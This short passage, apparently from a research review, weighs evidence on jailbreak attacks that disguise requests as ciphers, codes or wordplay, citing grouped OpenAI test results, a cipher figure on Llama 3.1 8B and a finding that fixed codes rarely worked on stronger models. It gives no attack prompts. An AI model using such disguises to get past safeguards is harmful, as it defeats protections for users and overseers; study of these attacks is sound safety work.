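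These results don't measure wordplay separately. OpenAI groups its fixed jailbreak tests by subject, so a success rate for cybersecurity combines all the disguises the attacking models used. The review by Mia and colleagues gives a separate figure for ciphers, but only on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

Franco found that fixed codes almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. This is the closest independent evidence on stronger models, but the tests included no puns, homophones or riddles.
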